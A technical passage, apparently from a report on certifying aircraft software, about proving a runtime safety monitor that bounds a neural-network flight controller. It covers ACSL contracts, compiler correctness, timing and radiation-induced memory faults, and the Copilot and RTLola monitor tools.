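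Giving the model only the English requirement keeps it from copying the code's errors into the contract, but the requirement can be wrong too. If a model had followed the misleading text of Dordowsky's temperature requirement, it would have written a contract that the correct code could not meet, and the failed proof would at least have been visible. If one model wrote both the code and the contract from the same misleading sentence, the two could agree and the proof would succeed despite the error.

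Airbus also generates its ACSL automatically, but its compiler translates a formal contract written by an engineer, using fixed rules that the company can test. A language model that starts from English has to interpret the requirement, so DO-333's check that the formula matches the requirement still applies. The reviewer should know what the function is for and should not have written the prompt. For a monitor, the reviewer would read perhaps a few hundred lines of ACSL, which is manageable and probably a better use of an expert's time than writing invariants.

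### Applying this to a monitor

At Airbus's rates, about three of the 30 C functions in a protective layer would need loop invariants, and perhaps one would need an interactive proof. This estimate is rough because a monitor may do more floating-point arithmetic than Airbus's code and must handle inputs that are not ordinary numbers, but its designers can also write it with proof in mind from the start.

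The financial case is weaker for a small monitor than for a large product. Every developer at Airbus takes a 12-day course before starting. For 60 developers, that is 720 days of training, or about a fifth of a day for each C function in the three products. If three people took the same course to prove 30 functions, the training would come to more than a day per function. Qualifying the proof tool is another largely fixed cost, and it could easily exceed the cost of the proofs.

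Airbus and Dassault also recover much of their investment in proofs by rerunning them when the software changes. Retraining the network doesn't necessarily require changing the monitor, which saves verification work but leaves fewer chances to reuse the proofs. The proofs would be a better investment if a company used the same monitor on several aircraft with different thresholds. For a single small monitor, unit tests may well be cheaper, and the main reason to pay for a proof would be that it covers the inputs nobody thought to test.

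## From proved source code to the running computer

A WP proof is about the C text of `limit_pitch`, but the aircraft's computer runs machine code that a compiler produced from that text. GCC, a widely used C compiler, assumes that NaNs and infinities never occur when it is run with the option `-ffinite-math-only`. `isfinite(cmd)` is then always true, so GCC may delete the test. The proof of the source code would still be valid, but a NaN could fail both comparisons and end up in `*out` with a return value of 1, which signals a good command.

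Compilers can also change the arithmetic slightly. Many processors can multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once where two separate instructions round twice, and some compilers use this combined instruction by default. If dx² + dy² in `separation_ok` is very close to 900, the executable may return a different answer from the one WP's Float model predicts. This would hardly matter for two aircraft 30 metres apart, but it means the proved statement isn't exactly true of the executable.

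Unit tests on the target computer check the compiler's output as well as the source code. Souyris and colleagues point out that a proof of source code doesn't check the compiler's output, so a compiler bug could make a proved property false in the executable. An applicant who gives up the unit tests must therefore show in some other way that the executable preserves the proved properties.

### Checking the compiler's work

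The traditional way is to compare the compiler's output with its input. Brahmi and colleagues note that Level A usually requires this source-to-object traceability analysis anyway. Engineers typically write a sample of each C construct their coding standard permits, compile the samples with the flight software's exact compiler version and options, and read the resulting assembly. For the limiter, they would look for the `isfinite` test, two comparisons and a store on each branch. This is easiest with optimisation off, because an optimising compiler merges and reorders statements, but unoptimised code runs more slowly.

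The samples also can't cover every combination of constructs. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs.

They had much less success with CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others developed together with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. After about six years of processor time, they had found errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover. CompCert's main theorem concerns a source program S and the assembly program A that the compiler produces from it:

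compile(S) = A and S has no undefined behaviour ⟹ every observable behaviour of A is a behaviour that S allows

Observable behaviour means the program's calls to external functions, its reads and writes of `volatile` variables, and whether it terminates. If the limiter's result reaches the control surfaces through a `volatile` hardware register, A can send only commands that S could have sent.

The condition about undefined behaviour applies to the whole program. If a sensor driver writes past the end of an array, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the limiter, so the applicant needs run-time error guards or a similar analysis for every function. The theorem also doesn't cover `*out`, which is internal to the program. CompCert may merge `limit_pitch` into its caller and never store `*out` in memory. To use the theorem, the applicant has to follow the proved contracts up the call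 chain to the register, or argue separately that the function's properties still hold after compilation.

CompCert's theorem doesn't cover the preprocessor, which replaces `LIM` with 15.0f, or the assembler and linker, which build the final file. It assumes that the processor behaves as CompCert models it and that the stack never runs out, and it doesn't cover execution time. Frama-C and CompCert also use separately written definitions of C, so someone has to justify that the two agree on the constructs the monitor uses.

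According to Brahmi and colleagues, Airbus was introducing CompCert on operational projects in 2018 so that it could optimise Level A code and skip the traceability analysis. An applicant who does this at Level A would presumably have to qualify CompCert at TQL-1, with its proof as a large part of the evidence.

Translation validation checks each compilation instead of the compiler. After every build, a separate program tries to prove that the executable is equivalent to the source. The company can keep its existing compiler, and only the validator has to be sound, but the validator may fail to prove a translation that is correct. Researchers have done this with GCC's output for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 9,500 lines of proved C. They left out the kernel's assembly routines and its `volatile` accesses, and a monitor would use `volatile` accesses to read a sensor.

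The last option is to run the integration tests with the contracts switched on. Frama-C's E-ACSL plug-in turns ACSL annotations into C code that checks them at run time. The team runs the tests once with these checks and once on the flight version, and compares the outputs. AdaCore describes the same practice for Ada, whose built-in checks can be kept for testing and removed for production. This adds fairly little work because the integration tests are mandatory anyway, but it covers only the inputs that the tests use. The checks can also miss an error that the compiler introduces, because they are compiled under the same assumptions as the code they check. If the compiler assumes that every number is finite, it may delete both the limiter's NaN check and the contract's.

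For a few hundred lines of monitor code that don't need to run fast, switching off optimisation and reading the assembly is probably the simplest choice. CompCert would be more attractive to a company that already uses it on larger programs.

### Execution time and stack

An executable that meets every contract may still produce its results too late. A `loop variant` shows only that a loop eventually ends, even if that takes an hour.

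Airbus bounds execution time with aiT, which analyses the executable. According to Souyris and colleagues, aiT uses a model of the processor and its memory controller to calculate an upper bound on each task's worst-case execution time. The true worst case may be lower, so the tool can reject a program that would always finish on time. Airbus's most critical programs run their tasks in an order fixed at design time, so checking that they meet their deadlines mostly means adding up the bounds.

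Suppose the protective layer runs every 20 milliseconds, and the bounds are 1 millisecond for the input checks, 12 for the network, 2 for the monitor and switch, and 2 for the recovery function. The total is 17 milliseconds, which fits. The sum has to include the recovery function even while the network is in control, because the monitor could trip in any cycle. A simple network is easy to analyse in one respect, since it performs the same number of multiplications for every input. (Whether the recovery function takes over soon enough to save the aircraft is a separate question.)

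Each task also has a fixed amount of stack, the memory that holds local variables and return addresses. If a task needs more, the processor may raise an exception in flight. Without memory protection, the task may instead overwrite other data, such as `latched`. StackAnalyzer calculates an upper bound on each task's stack use from the executable. Engineers then add the stack needed for interrupts and operating system calls.

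| Tool | What it analyses | What it shows | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiT | Executable | An upper bound on each task's execution time | An accurate model of the processor and memory |
| StackAnalyzer | Executable | An upper bound on each task's stack | Knowing which functions each call can reach |
| Astrée | C source code | No run-time errors, such as overflow or an invalid pointer | Property preservation |

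The tools also supply information to each other. When a program calls a function through a pointer, StackAnalyzer may be unable to determine which function will run, so Astrée works out the possibilities and writes them to a configuration file. Astrée can handle complete programs of 500,000 lines. It raises almost no false alarms on the type of control software its developers specialised it for, but a hand-written monitor may not be of that type.

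All three tools use abstract interpretation, so DO-333 covers them. *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* lists problems for which such analysis can earn credit, including stack overflows, missed deadlines, run-time errors and data races. Because aiT and StackAnalyzer analyse the executable itself, their results don't need a property preservation argument.

### Partitioning

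The network and the monitor may run on the same computer. DO-178C allows software of different assurance levels to share a computer if partitioning prevents one component from corrupting or delaying another. Without partitioning, all the software on the computer has to meet the highest level that any component requires. That would rule out most designs, because the monitor may well be at Level A and nobody knows how to bring a network to that level.

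Partitioning in space protects memory. The operating system sets up the processor's memory management unit so that the hardware blocks any write by the network's program outside its own region. This supports WP's assumption that no other task changes the monitor's variables. The exception is the buffer through which the network passes its command.

Time partitioning gives each program fixed windows in a repeating schedule. When the network's window ends, a timer interrupts it, whether or not it has finished, so a network that hangs can't stop the monitor from running. It can still leave a stale command in the buffer, and if that command is 5 degrees, it would keep passing the limiter. Each command therefore needs a cycle number or time stamp so that the monitor can reject stale ones.

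A large network strains this arrangement more than ordinary software does. A network with 10 million 4-byte weights that runs every 20 milliseconds would have to read 40 megabytes per cycle, or 2 gigabytes per second, mostly from main memory because the weights don't fit in the processor's cache. By the time the monitor's window starts, the network has probably pushed the monitor's data out of the cache, so the timing analysis should assume the cache holds nothing useful.

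An accelerator, a chip or part of a chip that does the network's arithmetic, usually reads and writes main memory directly, bypassing the processor's memory management unit. A wrong address could overwrite `latched` unless the computer has a second protection unit for such devices, set up correctly.

### Timing on multicore processors

On a processor with several cores, the network can run at the same time as the monitor. Separate time windows then no longer prevent the network from delaying the monitor, because the cores share the memory bus and often a cache. Suppose a read from main memory takes 100 nanoseconds, and the bus serves four cores in turn. The monitor's read may have to wait for three others and so take 400 nanoseconds. If the monitor's slowest path has 2,000 such reads, they could take 0.8 milliseconds instead of 0.2.

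That delay is still bounded, so the engineers could add it to the schedule. But if an accelerator can occupy the bus for long bursts, or the manufacturer doesn't publish the rules for sharing it, there may be no bound to calculate. Engineers can run programs designed to overload the bus and measure how much the monitor slows down, but the slowest run they see may not be the slowest possible. A bound that aiT calculated for one core running alone doesn't apply here.

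The FAA and EASA have separate guidance for multicore processors, AC 20-193 and AMC 20-193. Under this guidance, applicants are expected to identify how software on one core can interfere with software on another, and to show that critical software still finishes in time. Engineers can keep the other cores idle during the monitor's time window, or limit the memory traffic from the network's core. The cleanest solution is to give the protective layer its own small processor, so that the network can only send it messages. This adds hardware, but it lets the engineers use a simple chip whose timing they can analyse.

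### When memory changes by itself

Every proof of `limit_pitch` and `update_trip` assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. High-energy particles can break this assumption by flipping a bit in a memory cell or processor register, which is called a single-event upset. In a 32-bit floating-point number, one flipped bit can turn the limit of 15 degrees into 240, or a command of +10 into −10. If a particle resets `latched` from 1 to 0, the monitor could give control back to a network it had already rejected.

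A flipped bit in one of the network's weights matters less to the argument than one in the monitor's memory. The monitor should catch a dangerous command from the network whatever its cause, but nothing similar catches the effects of errors in the monitor's own memory.

In November 2025, this kind of fault led to one of the largest recalls in Airbus's history. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to investigators' records on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent mirror site. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA), the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot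 corrected it. It probably happened as control switched between the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers, known as ELACs.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identified ELAC B hardware running software standard L104 as vulnerable. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The remedy was to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight by loading the older software or replacing the computers.

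EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day. *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*, a Reuters report carried by CTV News, put the number of aircraft at about 6,000, more than half the A320-family fleet. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 were left to modify by 1 December. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still required the removal of L104 from the affected aircraft, but allowed other approved ELAC standards as well as L103+.

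The cause of the JetBlue incident is less certain than the recall might suggest. EASA's directive mentions only an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The American investigators refer to a concern with the ELAC's software design. Both accounts are compatible with Airbus's, because radiation can flip a bit whatever software is running, and the software's design helps determine whether the flipped bit moves the aircraft. Airbus told operators that all earlier software standards for the same ELAC B hardware did not have the vulnerability.

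The recall shows that a software update can remove protection against a hardware fault that the previous version tolerated. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the L104 update was meant to protect against in-flight loss of control. None of these accounts says that anyone had formally proved L104, so the recall isn't evidence that a proof failed.

### Designing the monitor for corrupted memory

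In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection in software. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, calls this a guess. Of the usual defences he describes, the main one is redundancy, such as three computers that do the same calculation and vote on the result. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but it doesn't protect the processor's registers and cache.

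Software can add another layer. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If an upset corrupted one copy, the software restored it from the others. A monitor could store `latched` the same way and read it through a voting function. This version leaves out the inversion for simplicity:

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
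    ensures a == b ==> \result == a;
    ensures a == c ==> \result == a;
    ensures b == c ==> \result == b;
    ensures a != b && a != c && b != c ==> \result == 1;
*/
int vote(int a, int b, int c);
```

The contract has no precondition, so its proof would cover every possible corruption of the three values. If all three differ, the function returns 1 and the recovery function stays in control.

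The compiler can remove this protection. In ordinary C, three variables that always receive the same value are always equal, so an optimising compiler may keep one copy and delete the vote. CompCert's theorem would permit this too, because it also assumes that memory keeps its values. Declaring the copies `volatile` forces the program to read all three.

A proof can make fragile code look safe. The contract of `update_trip` requires `bad` to be between 0 and 3 on entry, so a programmer could test for `bad == 3` or `bad >= 3`, and WP would prove either version. Suppose an upset changes `bad` from 2 to 6. A counter that stops increasing once it reaches 3 would stay at 6. The `bad == 3` test would then miss further invalid commands until a valid one reset the counter, while `bad >= 3` would trip in the next cycle. Industry guidance that Daniels summarises recommends avoiding equality tests to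 protect against upsets.

Voting fails if one particle corrupts two copies at once. *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* (2026) assumes that only upsets of several neighbouring cells cause functional faults in systems with error-correcting memory. For flight control systems with 1 megabyte of memory, it finds a significant risk from muons, a type of cosmic-ray particle, in every region if the chips use conventional transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. Newer transistor designs, FinFET and FD-SOI, are much more resistant. Engineers can reduce the risk further by storing the three copies far apart on the chip, but they need the manufacturer's data or radiation tests to show how far is enough.

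## Which parts of the protective layer can be proved

A sound compiler and protected memory only preserve an existing proof. The proofs of `limit_pitch` and `update_trip` were fairly easy because those functions only compare, copy and count. A complete protective layer must also cross-check sensors, predict where the aircraft is heading and steer it away from danger, and some of that code is much harder to prove.

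ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), known as F3269-21, divides the protective layer into four components. ASTM International, an American standards body, wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says it may also apply to some aspects of manned aircraft. It calls the learned controller a "complex function", a term for any function not developed to the accepted design standards. The four components around it must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires.

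| Component | What goes in | What comes out | Main difficulty for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Sensor readings and other data, trusted or not | Data that the other components may use | Rounding in the consistency checks |
| Safety monitor | The checked data, and sometimes the network's command | A choice of which controller has command | Predicting the aircraft's path |
| Switch | That choice and the competing commands | One command | Memory of earlier cycles |
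| Recovery function | The checked data | A command meant to keep the aircraft safe | The aircraft's response |

### Input manager

The input manager carries out the input checks. One of its jobs is to test what ASTM calls dynamic consistency, meaning that independent measurements agree with each other according to a known model. Detect-and-avoid systems, which keep unmanned aircraft away from other traffic, need such a test. Many aircraft broadcast their own position by radio, using a system called ADS-B, but a faulty or hostile transmitter can broadcast a false one. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, list RTCA's rules for comparing each broadcast with a second sensor that interrogates the other aircraft. One rule is that the two altitudes must differ by less than 200 feet:

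```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result != 0 <==>
      (\is_finite(a) && \is_finite(b) && \abs(a - b) < 200);
*/
int altitudes_agree(float a, float b)
{
    return isfinite(a) && isfinite(b) && fabsf(a - b) < 200.0f;
}
```

Under the Float model, the code can violate the contract even though the two look the same. In ACSL, `a - b` is the exact difference, whereas C rounds it. Subtracting two floating-point numbers of similar size is exact, so the two results can differ only near sea level. Suppose one source gives 200.0000153 feet, the next floating-point number above 200, and the other gives 0.00002. The exact difference is slightly below 200, so the contract requires the function to accept the pair. The computed difference rounds to 200, so the function rejects it.

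This would not harm any aircraft, but the proof in WP should still fail. The engineer could change the contract to allow either answer for differences between 199.9 and 200.1 feet. That makes the proof possible, but the contract no longer fixes the output for every input, which weakens its value as a replacement for structural coverage. Alternatively, the contract can describe the rounded subtraction, which keeps it exact but makes it harder to read.

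The proof also covers only what happens after a driver has turned radio messages into two altitudes. These can match and still be wrong if the other aircraft uses the same faulty altimeter for both its broadcast and its reply to the interrogation.

The network's command also needs checking. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, reports that the drafting group debated whether this command should pass through the input manager before it reaches the monitor and switch. The paper notes that designers may instead build the check into each component. `limit_pitch` does this with its `isfinite` test.

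### Safety monitor

The monitor compares the checked data with a trigger threshold, which lies inside the limits that the aircraft must not cross so that the recovery function has room to act. ASTM counts any crossing of those limits as a failure of the protective layer.

The simplest monitor is a threshold test followed by a persistence counter such as `update_trip`, which automatic provers handle very well. The counter adds a delay. If it waits for three 20-millisecond cycles, an aircraft closing at 20 metres per second travels another 1.2 metres, so the threshold has to allow for that distance.

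A better monitor for the wingman would take closing speed into account. Let d be the distance left before the 30-metre limit, v the closing speed and A the deceleration that the recovery function can achieve. The wingman can stop in time if v² ≤ 2Ad. Part of the contract could be:

```c
ensures \result != 0 ==> v <= 0 || v*v <= 2*A*d;
```

This clause works in one direction only, so the code may include a small margin that makes any rounding error trip the monitor early. But a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it, so a second clause should require the result 1 when v² is well below 2Ad. The proof is harder than for a plain threshold because the prover must handle products of variables and the rounding of each product.

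Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor of this kind explicit, because its designers work out the safe set in advance and the code only evaluates a formula. An implicit monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre in every cycle and checks whether the simulated aircraft stays within its limits. An implicit monitor suits aircraft whose safe set is too complicated to write down, but its code contains a loop and a model of the aircraft's motion.

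WP could prove that the loop checks every simulated state, using an invariant much like the one for `all_finite`. A contract for the simulation itself would have to repeat the equations of motion, perhaps with sines and cosines, for which automatic provers have little support. Even a successful proof would show only that the C code follows those equations. The loop also checks the state only at separate moments, so the aircraft could cross a limit between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest smaller time steps or a calculated safety margin to deal with this.

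### Switch

F3269 assigns the decision to the monitor, so the switch can be very simple. It receives a number that identifies a controller and passes on that controller's command. Its contract needs one case for each valid number and one for any other value, which should select the recovery function.

The difficult part is deciding when to give control back to the network. If that happened as soon as the aircraft re-entered the safe envelope, control could jump back and forth many times, which engineers call chattering. `update_trip` prevents this by latching until someone resets it. The F-16's ground collision system, Auto GCAS, latches only until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. The function below waits for 50 cycles in a row without a trip, which takes one second at 20 milliseconds per cycle:

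```c
struct sw { int recovering; int clear; };

/*@ requires \valid(s) && 0 <= s->clear <= 49;
    requires s->recovering == 0 ==> s->clear == 0;
    assigns s->recovering, s->clear;
    ensures 0 <= s->clear <= 49;
    ensures s->recovering == 0 ==> s->clear == 0;
    behavior trip:
      assumes trip != 0;
      ensures s->recovering != 0 && s->clear == 0;
    behavior normal:
      assumes trip == 0 && s->recovering == 0;
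      ensures s->recovering == 0;
    behavior wait:
      assumes trip == 0 && s->recovering != 0 && s->clear < 49;
      ensures s->recovering != 0 && s->clear == \old(s->clear) + 1;
    behavior release:
      assumes trip == 0 && s->recovering != 0 && s->clear == 49;
      ensures s->recovering == 0;
    complete behaviors;
    disjoint behaviors;
*/
void step_switch(int trip, struct sw *s)
{
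    if (!s->recovering) {
        if (trip) s->recovering = 1;
    }
    else if (trip) s->clear = 0;
    else if (++s->clear >= 50) {
        s->recovering = 0;
        s->clear = 0;
    }
}
```

The second `requires` clause states the invariant that the counter is zero whenever the network is in control. Without it, the proof of the `trip` case fails because the code doesn't reset the counter when a recovery begins. It relies on the previous recovery having done so. If the counter stood at 49 when a recovery began, the network would get control back after a single clear cycle. The `ensures` clauses guarantee the invariant for the next call, and induction over the cycles shows that every recovery lasts until 50 clear cycles have passed.

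Finding the invariant takes some thought, but the arithmetic is still easy. The same holds for interlocks, the conditions under which a recovery must not begin. Hobbs and colleagues list several for Auto GCAS, which must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. One proof covers all 256 combinations of eight such yes-or-no conditions.

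Copying the interlocks from a piloted aircraft could be dangerous. When a subsystem fails on the F-16, Auto GCAS stops intervening and the pilot keeps flying. With a learned controller, the same rule would leave the network flying without protection just when the sensors have become unreliable. WP would prove either version of the interlock, so the designers have to choose which rule to use.

### Recovery function

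A recovery function that levels the wings might command a roll rate proportional to the bank angle, up to some maximum. A contract could require the command to be finite, within the maximum and in the direction that reduces the bank. This is about as hard to prove as `limit_pitch`. The proof doesn't show that the wings become level, because that depends on the aircraft's physical response, which isn't part of the C code.

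Engineers can often prove that a controller settles by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, in which the controller applies the acceleration −x₁ − x₂. Their function is

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

The rate of change of V along the motion is (2.4x₁ + 0.2x₂)x₂ + (0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂)(−x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to −0.2x₁² − 2x₂². This is negative everywhere except at x₁ = x₂ = 0, so a system that starts with V ≤ 1 stays in that region and settles towards zero.

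That takes a few lines of algebra because the example has two variables and exact arithmetic. A flight computer updates its command in steps and rounds every result, both of which add small errors to the change in V. Close to zero, V falls very slowly while the rounding error stays about the same size, so one can usually prove only that the system reaches a small region around zero. A real aircraft also has many more variables, limited control surfaces and aerodynamic data from tables. Finding V and bounding the errors therefore requires numerical analysis, and WP can at best check some of the resulting inequalities.

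An implicit monitor can avoid part of this work because it simulates the recovery before allowing the network to continue. The recovery function only has to propose a manoeuvre, and if a new proposal fails the check, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a neural network could then generate the proposals. The proof would instead have to cover the simulation and the code that stores and replays the accepted manoeuvre. An applicant following F3269 would still have to assure the recovery function.

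Sometimes a person provides another layer of recovery. In an example for the standard Nagarajan and colleagues describe, an autopilot that learns in flight has a conventional recovery function as backup, and the pilot can take over if both fail. The software that disconnects the autopilot can have a contract, but the pilot's response needs other evidence.

### Switching or limiting

Simplex has been the name since the 1990s for an architecture that switches between a complex controller and a simple, dependable one. In its explicit form, the software predicts the next state under the network's command. If that state is in the safe set, the software uses the command; otherwise it uses the recovery function's command. If the recovery function always keeps the aircraft in the safe set when starting from a state in that set, either branch leads to another safe state, and by induction the modelled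 aircraft never leaves the set.

Auto GCAS is an implicit version with a single manoeuvre, the roll and pull-up that saved the student pilot. It predicts the path the aircraft would take during that manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when the path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer. Limiting the system to one manoeuvre makes it easier to verify and helps pilots trust it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

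Switching can be abrupt even when a small correction would be enough. `limit_pitch` makes only the smallest correction needed for a fixed range, but the acceptable range usually depends on the aircraft's state, which more advanced limiters take into account. Let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the safe envelope and zero at its edge. In each cycle, the limiter chooses the command u that solves this problem:

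minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the network's command, and ḣ is the rate at which h would change under u. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The constraint, called a barrier condition, therefore lets h fall quickly when the aircraft is far from the edge but not at all once the aircraft reaches it.

Take a vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, approaching at speed v. Its controller can choose any acceleration u from −1 to 1, where positive values speed it up. As with the wingman, it can stop in time if v² ≤ 2d, so h = 2d − v². Differentiating gives ḣ = −2v − 2vu. If α(h) is simply h, the barrier condition for v > 0 becomes

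u ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1

At d = 1.75 and v = 1, the right-hand side is 0.25. If the network outputs full acceleration, u_des = 1, the limiter reduces it to 0.25. At d = 0.5 and the same speed, the vehicle is at the edge of the safe set and the limiter commands full braking, −1. A switch would allow full acceleration until the last safe moment and then brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues found this difference in simulation, where the limiters intervened more gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the edge.

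With one command and one condition, the solution is a formula that a contract can state directly, with a separate case for v ≤ 0 to avoid dividing by zero and a small margin for rounding. An aircraft has several controls and usually several conditions, such as staying above the terrain and below a maximum speed. The limiter then has to solve a quadratic program, typically by improving an estimate over many loop iterations.

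Proving a full contract for that solver would raise problems that a comparison such as `cmd > LIM` does not. The contract would require that the result satisfy every barrier condition and that no other permitted command that does so be closer to u_des. The second requirement compares the result with infinitely many alternatives, so the loop invariant has to capture why the algorithm converges. Rounding can leave the result slightly outside a condition that it satisfies in exact arithmetic. The engineer also needs a limit on the number of passes, both for the timing analysis and because the conditions may have no common solution.

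The applicant may not need to prove the solver. For many aircraft models, each condition has the form a·u + b ≥ 0, where u is the solver's answer and a and b depend only on the current state. A short function can substitute the answer into every condition and engage the recovery function if any condition fails or no answer arrives in time. The short function's contract is a few multiplications and comparisons with a rounding margin. A bad solver could then make the limiter interfere too much, but an unsafe command still couldn't pass the check. This approach requires a recovery function, which Hobbs and colleagues already recommend for when the solver finds no solution.

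### Generating monitors with Copilot

An engineer can describe the monitor in a specialised language and generate the C code from it, instead of writing the C and a contract for each function. NASA researchers and others developed the Copilot language for this purpose. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes Copilot and CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks the generated C.

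A Copilot specification consists of streams, which are endless sequences of values, one for each time step. The rule behind `update_trip` would be a stream that is true when the command is invalid now and was invalid at the previous two steps. The compiler works out how much history each stream needs and stores it in a ring buffer, a fixed array in which new values overwrite the oldest. It then generates a C function, `step`, that updates the buffers. When a monitored condition is true, `step` calls a handler that the rest of the application supplies.

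Scott and colleagues explain their proof with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. In the specification, the temperatures form an infinite list. In C, they occupy an array `buf` of length 5, and an index `idx` marks the oldest. The two correspond at time n if

value n + i of the stream = buf[(idx + i) mod 5], for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

CopilotVerifier proves a bisimulation, which is a step-by-step match between the specification and the program. It shows that the two correspond at the start, that they still correspond after each step if they did before it, and that in each step they call the same handlers with the same arguments. By induction, they behave identically however long they run.

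To prove the second part, the tool compiles the C code to LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form between C and machine code. Another program, Crucible, then executes one step with symbols in place of numbers, so the result covers all possible values. An automatic solver checks the resulting formulas. The thermostat has 5 goals about the starting values and 44 about the step, 30 of which concern array bounds. The engineer normally doesn't have to write contracts or loop invariants.

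Running the verifier on Copilot's own test examples exposed compiler errors that the developers have since fixed. Scott and colleagues cite eight, including two in which the generated program misused memory, four in which the C code was wrong in some other way, and two in which its meaning differed from the specification. One of the last two affected the function that returns the sign of a number, which gave 0 for an input of zero in the specification but 1 in the generated C. Scott and colleagues think Copilot's randomised tests would have been unlikely to find some of the memory errors.

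They also verified a monitor that detects when an unmanned aircraft comes too close to other traffic. The solver took less than a second to prove the main goal, which was that the C program raises the alarm exactly when the specification does. The proof was quick because CopilotVerifier, by default, only checks that the specification and the C program apply the same floating-point operations to the same values in the same order, without modelling what those operations do. That is sound for comparing the two, but if a specification fails to handle NaNs, as the first limiter did, the generated C will have the same flaw and the proof will still succeed. An optional mode uses IEEE arithmetic, but it stops if the monitor contains a function such as sine.

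### Flights at NASA Langley, and the tool's limits

Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center flew with Copilot monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. The monitors warned before dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Scott and colleagues mention no learned controller on these drones, and describe the monitors as raising alerts rather than taking control.

The team made three claims to show that the monitors were safe to fly, but proved only that the C code matched the specification. Randomised tests and memory measurements supported the claim that the monitors used bounded time and memory, and more randomised tests supported the claim that they wouldn't crash. For a certified aircraft, an analysis tool such as aiT would be stronger evidence of timing than random tests.

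Scott and colleagues are open about what else the result depends on:

- CopilotVerifier trusts the Clang compiler to translate C into bitcode, and trusts Crucible's model of what the bitcode means.
- It checks code compiled without optimisation. If the team builds the flight version with another compiler or other settings, somebody must show that the behaviour stays the same.
- It assumes that the handlers don't alter the monitor's memory or commit run-time errors.
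- It can't discover invariants. In one example, an array index alternates between 1 and 0, but the tool can't tell that it always stays below 2. The user can state this as a property, which the tool then assumes without proving.

The last of these matters most to an applicant. In `step_switch`, WP has to prove that each call preserves the invariant. A property that a Copilot user adds to make a proof succeed needs separate justification, and a false one could hide a real error.

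The verifier took just under a year to build and contains 1,854 lines of code, not counting the libraries it uses. Its developers are still working to produce evidence that auditors will accept. An earlier approach in Copilot, closer to Airbus's, generated ACSL contracts along with the C code and checked them with Frama-C, but engineers sometimes had to edit the contracts by hand before the proofs succeeded.

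*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes another NASA project, which starts at an earlier stage, with the requirements. The plan is to write them in a tool called FRET, turn them into Copilot monitors and run the monitors alongside ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous unmanned aircraft. These monitors also alert an operator, who then has to return the aircraft to a safe state.

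### RTLola monitors for air taxis

RTLola, a language from the CISPA research centre in Germany, also describes monitors as streams, and adds real-time operations such as averaging over the last 60 seconds. Before generating a monitor, its tools calculate how much memory the monitor needs and check that the streams have no circular dependencies. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on the German Aerospace Center's unmanned helicopters. The monitor runs on a programmable chip, with formal guarantees that it does not interfere with the flight software.

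Volocopter, a German maker of electric air taxis and cargo drones, then used the language in aircraft development. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that ran first on recorded flight logs, then with simulated systems, then on the aircraft's hardware, and in some cases during test flights of the VoloDrone. One monitor predicted when the drone would leave its permitted area. Another checked that a remote-control computer switched to its backup within 200 milliseconds of losing the main connection.

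Baumeister and colleagues' main finding was that the specifications stayed stable while the connections to the aircraft kept changing. They kept the generated monitor fixed and put replaceable adapters around it to convert incoming data. A proof of the monitor would remain valid after such changes, but each new adapter would need its own evidence. In the test flights, the monitor reported to the ground station and did not take control. They present automatic recovery as a possible next step.

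Torens and colleagues reviewed DO-178C's objectives for an RTLola monitor that checks ADS-B data. They treat RTLola specifications as the low-level requirements and generate Rust code from them, with comments that trace each piece of code to its requirement. They claim no special credit for this and assume ordinary reviews and tests. Qualifying the RTLola compiler could reduce that work, though at Level A the compiler would need to be qualified to TQL-1.

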